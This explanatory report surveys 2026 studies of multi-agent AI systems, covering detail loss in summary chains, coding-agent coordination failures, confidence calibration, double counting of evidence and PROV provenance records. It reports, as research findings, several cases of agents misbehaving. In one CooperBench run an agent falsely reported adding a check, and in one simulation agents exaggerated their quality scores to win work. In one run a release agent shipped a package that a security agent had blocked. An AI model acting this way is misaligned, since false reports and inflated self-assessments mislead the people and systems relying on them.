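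Agents often have to decide what matters and pass on only that. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a news article with the next agent, and repeated this 100 times. Of 26 details in the article, 8.8 survived on average. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, and percentages lasted only slightly longer.

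If the email from Supplier B's sales desk went through such a chain, "probably" and "70%" would be among the first details lost, while the quantity, 400, would probably remain. The result would look much like the logistics agent's original message, "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday".

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten texts that gave the same facts with different degrees of certainty. The texts began almost five points apart on a ten-point scale of assertiveness and ended 0.6 points apart, so a receiver at the end of the chain could learn almost nothing from the wording about how sure the source had been. People who read articles from the end of such chains found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

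Editing causes losses too. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of the time had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. After two edits, the same models had lost only 3% to 6%, so a short chain can make a model look much safer than it is.

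The strongest evidence on repeated summaries comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), which tested six models on small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, with each agent leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of every game fitted within that limit, but all six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

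Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list of what they had confirmed made little difference. Letting them read the full record of earlier rounds before writing each note helped much more, because most of the loss had come from summarizing summaries. For the stronger models, access to the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest, even though notes were still limited to 300 characters.

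Cao and Dou's result is harder to extend to longer material because their claims were single sentences, so an agent that copied the claim field passed on the whole original. When an agent condenses a 20-page report, the next agent needs access to the report itself. In practice, an agent may also merge claims from several sources into one sentence, and a single source field is then not enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, describes reliably tracing individual claims through such changes as an open problem.

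### When a chain corrects errors and when it spreads them

Rewriting can also improve a claim. Cao and Dou compared every output with the original, so they counted a correction as a contradiction or a loss. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues instead compared outputs with reference facts and found that unsupported content decreased along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

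They then traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them and weakened another 19.4%, bringing those closer to the facts. It left 21.3% as unsupported as before and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases it spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Deletions and needless changes help explain how both unsupported content and accuracy could fall.

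The improvement could come from the chain or from Llama 3 70B, because in the main experiment GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always went last. GPT-5.3's average score for unsupported content equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the average for third agents to six decimal places.

A smaller test with other orders suggests that it comes from both. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 or 0.338, which was better than its 0.418 as first agent but worse than chains that ended with Llama, which scored 0.263 or 0.271. Llama seems to cause most of the loss of accuracy, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had an accuracy of about 0.79, the same as GPT-5.3's first drafts.

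The agents in these chains also had more information than Cao and Dou's text-only agents. Each saw the original question and every earlier answer, rather than one summary. Liu's experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal. An agent needs to see the original question to notice that an answer has drifted from it.

Whether an error spreads also depends on what later steps do with it. After the third step, Zeng replaced a name in the handoff with a wrong one. The wrong name survived to the sixth step in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and did no detectable harm to the other 11 facts. The formats preserved the wrong name about as well as the right one.

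In *OrchestraBench* (2026), by contrast, an early error usually corrupted the work that followed. The test placed one error at the start of a chain of calculations by Claude models. On average, the error corrupted 0.93 later stages in chains of three stages and 4.67 in chains of seven. The task itself partly explains this spread, since a correct calculation with a wrong number still gives a wrong result. Errors from tools did not spread, because the agent redid the calculation by hand.

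Short chains can hide this kind of damage. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model seemed not to carry errors forward in chains of four steps, but almost all of its few errors fell on the last step, with no later steps to affect. In chains of six steps, earlier errors did reduce later accuracy.

Provenance fields alone would not stop such an error. Cao and Dou note that their framework neither verifies nor blocks claims. In its best results, a FEVER claim with too little evidence reached the fifth agent unchanged, with no more support than it had at the start. A receiver that reads the support status can still act on it, but the experiment did not test whether any agent would. A valid record can also be wrong, as the drug identifiers at Veterans Affairs were.

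Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, went further with software that sits between the agents, traces where each claim came from, and intervenes when an error begins to spread. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Such a check still needs something to compare a claim with, and the available evidence could not settle whether the claims Cao and Dou chose were true.

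## Coding agents that exchange messages and still fail to coordinate

Code is easier to check than the claims in Cao and Dou's chains, because researchers can run it. If two agents write parts of one program, tests can show whether the parts work together, regardless of what the agents told each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to study pairs of coding agents that could message each other freely.

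### Two features in one program

CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same library code, and each adds one feature without seeing the other's assignment. The researchers wrote code that contains both features, which shows that they are compatible. But in 77% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

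The two agents work in separate copies of the code and can't see each other's edits. Either can send a message in ordinary language at any time, and it appears in the other's next prompt. When both finish, software merges their changes, a small language model repairs trivial conflicts, and the researchers run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

Khatua and colleagues compared these pairs with a single agent that had both assignments and with pairs that could not send messages:

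| Model | One agent, both features | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The two strongest models completed more than 40% fewer tasks when they worked in pairs than when they worked alone, and messages made no significant difference. Agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, split about evenly among plans, questions and updates. On a sample of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

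Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks when they could exchange messages and 14% when they couldn't. Further repairs to the merged code raised both figures to 28%, so the messages seem to have prevented mostly conflicts that software could fix anyway.

### Promises, expectations and unanswered questions

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause.

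- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent clearly announced its plan, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Unkept commitments (32%).** In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. The merged code did not contain the check.
- **Poor communication (26%).** One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

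These percentages represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, and other readers might sort some of them differently. Still, an extra message field would have helped little in the largest group, because the receiver already had the information. In the second group, the sender said what it would do and then didn't do it. Treating the promise as a public commitment, as Singh proposed, would show who was at fault but would not supply the missing check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the finished lines into their messages, which would at least give the partner something to inspect.

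### A default value that nobody compared

One failed run involved Jinja, a library that fills web pages with data. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as the same place. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the opening lines of the same function.

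1. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and that both options would go in together to avoid a conflict.
2. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish.
3. Agent 1 told Agent 2 to add `reverse: bool = False` immediately after `case_sensitive`.
4. Agent 2 put both options into its own copy, again to avoid a conflict.
5. Agent 2 reported that the function now had `case_sensitive=True`, the opposite of the correct default. Neither agent noticed, and the task failed.

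The agents had exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where to edit, but they lacked context. Agent 1 needed to say that the default was `False`, that this matched Jinja's existing `sort` filter, and that anyone who copied the option had to copy the value too. Agent 2 needed to say, before writing any code, that it would include Agent 1's option and which default it would use.

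A single message about the default might not have prevented the failure, although Khatua and colleagues conclude that it would have. By their own account, Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should be `False`, and Agent 2's report explicitly contradicted this. The agents needed to compare two messages they already had. If both had put the function's opening lines in a fixed field, ordinary software could have flagged the mismatch between `True` and `False`.

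The instructions probably contributed as well. Every agent's prompt included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and to give exact file paths and line numbers, but none to agree on default values or behavior. Agents that wrote 3,000 words about line numbers were following these instructions. The researchers had revised the prompt several times with only marginal gains, but most of the revisions they describe also aimed to avoid conflicting edits.

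### How many failures lie between agents

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how common such breakdowns are outside paired coding. It examined seven popular systems in which several agents work on one task. Experts read logs of the agents' work and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Their agreement with each other was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled 1,642 logs with the same list, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

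About 32% of the failures arose between agents. The rest came from the system's design or from poor checking of the result. Better messages probably could not have prevented all the failures between agents, because the most common kind, at about 13% of all failures, was an agent whose actions did not match its own reasoning. Failing to ask for clarification accounted for about 7%, and withholding information for less than 1%. Cemri and colleagues also thought that better protocols alone would often not be enough.

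The figure for withheld information may be too low. A log records only the messages an agent sent, so a reader can easily overlook one it should have sent but didn't.

### Deciding whether to send anything

*Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, concentrates on this earlier decision. Before an agent words a message, it has to choose between acting alone, letting another agent go first, and sending something to a particular receiver. The paper describes five ways to get this wrong:

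- **Relevance–value confusion:** the agent treats a message about the receiver's work as useful, although it would not improve the result.
- **Generic-informativeness false negatives:** the agent drops a message that seems to say little, such as a default value, although this receiver needs it.
- **Proposal or shortlist loss:** the agent considers only a few possible messages, and the useful one is not among them.
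- **Context aliasing:** two situations look the same to the agent, although only one of them calls for a message.
- **Wording leakage:** two phrasings of the same content lead the receiver to act differently.

The proposed remedy first discards messages that certainly can't help. It then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of sending each remaining message against acting or waiting, and sends the chosen one as a standard record. The paper demonstrates the failures with small artificial cases, which show that they can happen but not how often.

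Newer models stay silent when they should ask other agents for information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organization, held private documents, and had a directory of the other agents. Whether an agent contacted anyone depended mostly on whether its task named the documents that another agent held. In one legal case, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead agent never asked for it.

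The lead agent sent no message, so no message field could have helped it. A directory entry that listed the report might have helped, if the agent had read the entry.

### Missing information or missing teamwork

A capable human developer would have asked about the default value without a form. Khatua and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to a lack of "social intelligence" and recommend training agents to work together. If they are right, extra message fields would help little. Testing this requires keeping the model the same and changing the information it receives.

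Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, came close to doing so. They gave pairs of agents two kinds of coding task. In "contradictory" tasks, both agents must change the same code and their separate solutions clash, although a joint solution exists. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code must agree on how they exchange data. Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than those in CooperBench, achieved these results:

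| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both assignments | 62% | 86% |
| Pair, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Pair, aware but without messages | 26% | 60% |
| Pair with free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Pair with an inbox each and set points for exchanging plans | 32% | 77% |
| Pair with messages and each other's full assignment | 56% | 83% |
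| One agent after the other, on the same code | 54% | 77% |

The effect of information is clearest on contradictory tasks. When agents could see their partner's assignment, success rose from 32% under the best messaging arrangement to 56%, which was not significantly below the single agent's 62%. Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding software, the average rose from 28% to 48%, compared with 60% for a single agent. The models were the same, so a fixed lack of skill can't explain the improvement. However, some of it may be due to other changes to the prompt, which now stated that both assignments had to work after the merge and gave agents a command for waiting up to 90 seconds for a reply.

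The assignment seems to have helped agents decide who should do what. When they had it, 85% of pairs on contradictory tasks named one agent to edit the disputed code. Pairs that did so succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 29% for those that did not. (In 15% of runs, one agent simply did both assignments while the other withdrew, which would hardly work for a company with hundreds of agents.)

Other results support the skill explanation. The agents left about a third of their messages unread and read less than a quarter before making their first edit, because they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. On contradictory tasks, having agents exchange plans at set points raised the share of runs with concrete agreements from 46% to 72%. But when both methods used a shared file, success rose only from 20% to 22%. On these tasks, 61% of pairs that agreed on a design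 still produced conflicting edits, often because both agents then edited the same function.

*CooperBench* rules out unread messages as the whole explanation, because its software put every message into the receiver's next prompt and pairs still failed.

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tried to measure the two causes separately. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half of a small program component without exchanging messages. Hiding information from them accounted for 11 percentage points of the loss in accuracy, and dividing the work accounted for another 16. The 16-point figure may be unusually high because the prompts told one agent to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which are incompatible.

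Chacón Sartori also gave the two halves to a third agent to combine. With the full specification, it reached 89%, about the same as one agent writing everything. A report of where the halves conflicted added nothing. Knowing that `True` and `False` conflict is little help to an agent that doesn't know which one the program needs. But an agent with the full specification can also rewrite the halves, so this experiment is weak evidence of how well agents can cooperate.

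The evidence suggests that a required field for the agent's assignment could make up for one weakness in teamwork. An agent can copy its assignment into its first message without a special format, and a more skillful agent would probably do so whenever it mattered. A protocol could make this automatic where the assignment isn't confidential, but it couldn't make the receiver read the assignment in time or keep its promises.

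Agents can also ignore a clearly stated intent if nothing enforces it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, a security agent marked a malicious software package `BLOCK`, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The researchers found that replacing A2A with a direct relay did not systematically change the results. They recommend structured fields for what agents can do, where information came from and what agents may disclose, but did not test whether such fields help.

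Some developers would rather reduce the need for messages. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before any agent starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will work at the same time. It also schedules changes to shared code to be merged before the work that depends on them begins. This could have prevented the Jinja failure by making Agent 2 wait for Agent 1's finished code. However, someone must know in advance which parts of the code each assignment will affect, which is difficult when different people assign the work independently.

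*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes combining declared intent with enforcement. Agents state which changes they plan to make, and the system decides whether those plans can coexist, even as the plans change. A planned experiment on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half with conflicts and half without, would test more directly whether a structured statement of intent helps when software acts on it. The experiment had not taken place when the proposal appeared in July 2026.

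## Confidence scores that mislead the receiver

A coding agent can check its partner's claims by running the merged code, but the purchasing agent at the bicycle factory won't know until Friday whether Supplier B will deliver by then. The purchasing agent has to decide beforehand how much to trust the claim. A confidence score can help with that decision only if the score is accurate and the receiver knows what evidence it is based on.

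### What a stated 70% should mean

A source is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Suppose Supplier B's sales desk gave 50 deliveries last year a 70% chance of arriving on time. If 35 arrived on time, the desk was well calibrated. If only 25 did, it was overconfident, and the factory should read its 70% as 50%.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still be of little use. If 70% of Supplier B's deliveries arrive on time, the desk can give every delivery a 70% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help the factory decide which orders need a backup. A better desk might give two thirds of the deliveries 95% and the rest 20%, and be right about both groups. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the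 outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The first desk would average 0.21 and the second 0.085.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they answered only 79% of the questions correctly. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2% on average, but they were right only 9.6% of the time. Most of the models were underconfident on easy science questions.

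Newer models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. A receiver therefore can't interpret a reported confidence of 0.9 without knowing which model produced it.

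A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, almost entirely separate from the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two made the stated scores much more accurate. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a customer's agent does not have under A2A.

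### One page counted three times

Even perfectly calibrated scores can mislead a receiver that combines them. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with even odds that a new brake will pass a safety test, and three agents each report that it is 80% likely to pass, which is odds of 4 to 1.

- If the three agents have independent evidence, such as tests from three laboratories that make unrelated errors, the purchasing agent can multiply the odds. The result is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%.
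- If all three read the same page on the manufacturer's website, the second and third reports add nothing, and the answer stays at 80%.

The three messages could look identical in both cases. A purchasing agent that wrongly assumes independence will expect such brakes to fail about once in 65 tests, when they fail once in five. Better calibration would not fix this, because each 80% was correct. The agent needs to know where each claim came from. People also wrongly assume independence, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several studies of this mistake under the name correlation neglect.

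Reports often overlap without being exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well models handle this overlap. In each of 2,976 puzzles, a model had to estimate the probability of a hidden fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers varied how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, and told the model exactly how the reports were generated. The table shows how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get, and how much Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

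| Dependence between the reports | Correct weight, in independent reports | Probability, starting from even odds | Weight Haiku gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three exact copies almost as much weight as three separate findings. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.01 of the correct weight at both intermediate levels. GPT-6 Luna gave three partly dependent reports less weight than a single report deserves. Reasoning may explain some of these differences, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with that mode off.

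A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues found that this helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when their errors were unrelated. Opus and Sol followed the instruction precisely, which moved their previously correct answers by about 21 percentage points on a typical puzzle when the errors were unrelated. A blanket rule is therefore a poor substitute for information about how the reports depend on each other. The best models hardly needed a rule when they had that information, but ordinary messages between agents rarely include it.

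Naming the document would not always be enough either. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), up to 32 agents each extracted a figure from the same document. Averaging all 32 figures reduced the variance of the error by only 18% compared with using one. The variance would have fallen by about 65% if the agents had misread the document in unrelated ways. The most likely explanation is that agents built on the same model make similar mistakes, so a receiver may also need to know which model read the document.

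A correct probability can still leave out what the receiver needs. Suppose one agent knows the width of a brake and another knows the width of the bicycle frame. Neither can tell whether the brake fits, so each reports 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two numbers. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) tested such a compatibility task. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the correct answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. In another task, where agents monitored a machine using independent readings, the probabilities alone were enough.

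### A false label in the LDP experiment

The LLM Delegate Protocol, or *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), supplies much of the information about models that A2A leaves out. It gives each agent an identity card with more than 20 fields, including its model and a quality score for each skill. Choosing agents by these cards made easy tasks about 12 times faster than choosing by skill names alone, but it did not improve the quality of the work. Each result also comes with a record of which model produced it, its confidence score, and whether anyone has verified it. The record has no field for the documents an agent used, so a receiver could not tell from it that three agents had read the same page.

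Prakash tested these records on 15 tasks that required combining the opinions of three small models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the combined answers on a ten-point scale. In the misleading condition, one of the three opinions came with a false record that gave the opinion's confidence as 0.99 and marked it as verified.

| Provenance | Mean quality | Standard deviation |
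|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7.65 | 1.21 |
| None | 7.85 | 1.84 |
| One false record | 6.85 | 2.66 |

Prakash concluded that a protocol with unverified confidence scores may be worse than one with no scores at all, because receivers can't tell which scores are calibrated. The averages point that way, since the false record cost a full point compared with no provenance. But 15 tasks are very few for scores that vary this much. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

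√(2.66²/15 + 1.84²/15) ≈ 0.84

The drop is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors. Even if the false record had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear roughly one time in four.

The paper reports no significance test for this comparison. Its stated method is the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of scores in two groups, but the only p-value it gives for this experiment is 0.47, for accurate provenance against none. The text calls the harm from false provenance significant, but the summary table, which marks significant results with an asterisk, has no asterisk beside that result. A separate calibration score fell from 9.33 without provenance to 7.87 with false provenance, a drop of about 1.9 standard errors. That is closer to the usual threshold of about two but still short of it. Comparing the scores task by task might give a clearer answer but would require the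 individual scores.

A further problem for Prakash's conclusion is that the harmful record contained a false statement that someone had verified the result. This makes the experiment better evidence about forged verification than about confidence scores that are honest but unverified. Prakash presents LDP's verification fields as the remedy, but the false record used those same fields. They can protect a receiver only if someone other than the sender fills them in, or if the receiver can check them.

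Accurate provenance didn't help either, although Cao and Dou's chains preserved claims much better when they included provenance fields. Perhaps there was little to gain, because accurate copies of confidence scores can't do much to separate good answers from bad ones if small models nearly always report high confidence.

A follow-up paper, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), reports a simulation of ten agents in which three exaggerated their quality scores to attract work, enough to rank above all the honest ones. A program that always chose the agent with the highest score therefore always chose an exaggerator, and the average quality of the work was 0.55. Choosing at random gave 0.68, and choosing by true quality gave 0.95.

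This result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 combinations, and self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only ten. The result was also weaker in a small test with Claude models, where self-reported scores led to an average grade of 8.90 over ten tasks, against 9.30 for random choice. Choosing the best model every time also gave 9.30, so these tasks left little room for good information to help. The follow-up added a label to each quality score to distinguish an agent's own claim from a measurement of its past work or an outside assessment. The label could stop a receiver from treating all scores alike, provided an exaggerating agent can't write its own label.

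### How receivers use a peer's confidence

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that adding confidence scores can fail because the sender states a poor score, or because the receiver ignores a good one or reacts to it wrongly. They therefore trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to state calibrated scores and to use the scores of other agents.

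Averaged over six sets of questions, the trained models' accuracy was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than in ordinary debate. But a simple majority vote without any debate also beat ordinary debate, and the trained models were only about 1 to 2.5 points more accurate than that vote. Zhu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of debate, that weighting answers by confidence moves the group towards the truth on average if more confident answers are more often correct. That condition fails if agents exaggerate their confidence, or if nearly every score is close to 100%.

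A receiver can also accept a claim it is able to refute. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million trials with 12 models. In one example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The researchers tested separately whether a model could recognize a wrong answer and whether it would use that answer in its own work. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. Models also gave an answer more or less weight depending on its claimed source, although nothing confirmed that source.

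In the same trials, models accepted a wrong answer more readily if it was a mistake they were already likely to make. Two copies of a model tend to share such mistakes, so one copy may be a poor check on the other, even if both report their confidence honestly.

### Judging a source by its past answers

A receiver can avoid relying on self-reported scores by looking at how often a source has been right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found that models don't do this well when they see the source's past and new answers together. They gave small models the past answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with both peers' answers to a new question. Then they reversed which peer was right on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. In the version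 where peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed little, and one model's accuracy on coding questions rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. The models had mostly judged the new answers by how convincing they looked.

In Epistemic Context Learning, the receiver first sees only the peers' past answers and writes a profile of how reliable each peer is. It then gets the new question, the peers' new answers and the profile, but not the past answers. This prevents a persuasive new answer from influencing how the receiver judges the peers' past answers.

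The method helped most when peers tried to mislead. In one test, one peer was always right and three gave answers with deliberate errors. On general-knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 84.4% without the record to 97.8% with it. When all four peers tried to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%. The test sets were small, with 90 general-knowledge and 40 science questions, so this drop amounts to only three questions.

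A record is also unusually easy to read when the agent was always right or always wrong. The receiver saw only five past rounds, and an agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting five in a row correct. A factory would need many more deliveries to tell a good supplier from an excellent one, but it would at least know which deliveries arrived. The record, as Zhou and colleagues define it, contains past questions and answers but not the correct answers, so the receiver has to judge for itself who was right.

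Past performance can also mislead. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with their two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% because it now trusted the peer with the good record. The same problem could arise when a supplier changes owners or an agent switches to a cheaper model. A good record on one subject may also be a poor guide to performance on another. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) addresses this by checking how a peer performed in similar past debates. If the peer was usually right in those, the receiver marks the peer's new answer as high confidence, whatever score the peer gave itself.

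Stated confidence scores and records of past outcomes are more useful together than either is alone. If the factory finds that only half the deliveries Supplier B rated 70% likely to arrive on time did so, it can treat the next 70% as 50% and keep its backup supplier. To do this, it has to record each outcome under the sales desk that made the forecast. If messages identify only the logistics agent that passed the forecast on, Supplier B's late deliveries will lower the factory's trust in everything that agent sends, including forecasts from suppliers that are nearly always right.

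## Provenance records for messages between agents

The factory can hold Supplier B's sales desk to its forecasts only if each forecast arrives with a record of where it came from and who handled it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records. PROV predates today's AI agents but needs only small additions to describe their work.

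### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a web page, a message or a car. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as editing a file. An agent is a person, an organization, a running program or anything else that bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. An AI agent and the company that runs it are therefore both PROV agents.

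Seven main relations connect these elements:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `used` | An activity used an entity |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity produced an entity |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | One entity came from another, for example through copying or editing |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears responsibility for an entity |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent bears responsibility for an activity |
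| `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another, which keeps some of the responsibility |
| `wasInformedBy` | One activity used something that another activity produced |

Suppose Supplier B's sales desk had put its forecast on a web page instead of in an email. The page gives a 70% chance that 400 single brakes will be ready by Friday. An extraction agent copies the forecast into a small data file. The logistics agent summarizes the file as "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" and sends this to the purchasing agent, which plans the factory's orders. In PROV's notation, without the lines that declare each element, the record could look like this:

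```
wasAttributedTo(page, sales_desk)

used(extract, page, 2026-12-07T09:00:00)
wasGeneratedBy(forecast, extract)
wasDerivedFrom(forecast, page)
wasAssociatedWith(extract, extraction_agent)

used(summarize, forecast, 2026-12-07T09:01:00)
wasGeneratedBy(message, summarize)
wasDerivedFrom(message, forecast)
wasAssociatedWith(summarize, logistics_agent)

used(plan_orders, message, 2026-12-07T09:05:00)
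wasAssociatedWith(plan_orders, purchasing_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(purchasing_agent, factory)
```

With this record, the purchasing agent or a person at the factory can answer several questions:

- **Who made the claim first?** The message derives from the forecast file, which derives from the page, and the sales desk is responsible for the page.
- **Is a second message independent?** If the inventory agent's message also derives from `page`, the two messages count as one source.
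- **How old is the claim?** The extraction agent read the page at 9:00. If the sales desk changed the page at noon, the message is out of date.
- **Where did the 70% go?** If the saved forecast file contains it and the message doesn't, the logistics agent dropped it.
- **What needs correcting if the page was wrong?** Following the relations in the other direction leads to the factory's order plan.

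The record doesn't show whether the message is a report or an instruction, or how likely the delivery is. PROV has no standard attribute for intent or confidence. A company can add its own, such as `ex:chance="0.7"`, but the receiver then needs to know what the number measures, as with A2A's metadata.

Using something is also different from deriving something from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the extraction agent might open five pages and take the forecast from only one. PROV has no rule for identifying that page, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

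This makes it easy to write a false record. The logistics agent could list a page that nobody opened, and the record would still be valid PROV. The W3C standard lets a set of provenance statements have its own provenance, so the purchasing agent can at least learn who wrote the record. The purchasing agent would learn more from a record written by someone other than the logistics agent.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that takes this approach. Its recorder observes the agent's files from outside and notes which step produced each one and what that step read. When the recorder reaches a limit, it marks the step as incomplete. For example, it stores at most 200 file links per step and reports how many it left out. Eon's assistant, by contrast, dropped unreadable provenance without notice. But even an outside recorder can only show that a step read a file,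 not that the step's conclusion came from it.

### Provenance in health records

FHIR, the health record standard, already uses PROV in its Provenance resource. According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, each record covers one activity. The `target` is what the activity produced, the `entity` is what it used, and the `agent` is who or what took part. Only the target and at least one agent are required. HL7 has mapped every part of the resource to W3C's PROV model, so software can convert these records into PROV.

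One of HL7's own examples resembles the extraction agent. Many hospitals run software that reads an older version 2 message and creates FHIR resources from it. If the message contained a glucose result, the software could record the conversion like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "Observation/glucose-1" }],
  "agent": [{
    "type": { "text": "assembler" },
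    "who": { "reference": "Device/converter" }
  }],
  "entity": [{
    "role": "source",
    "what": { "reference": "Binary/original-message" }
  }]
}
```

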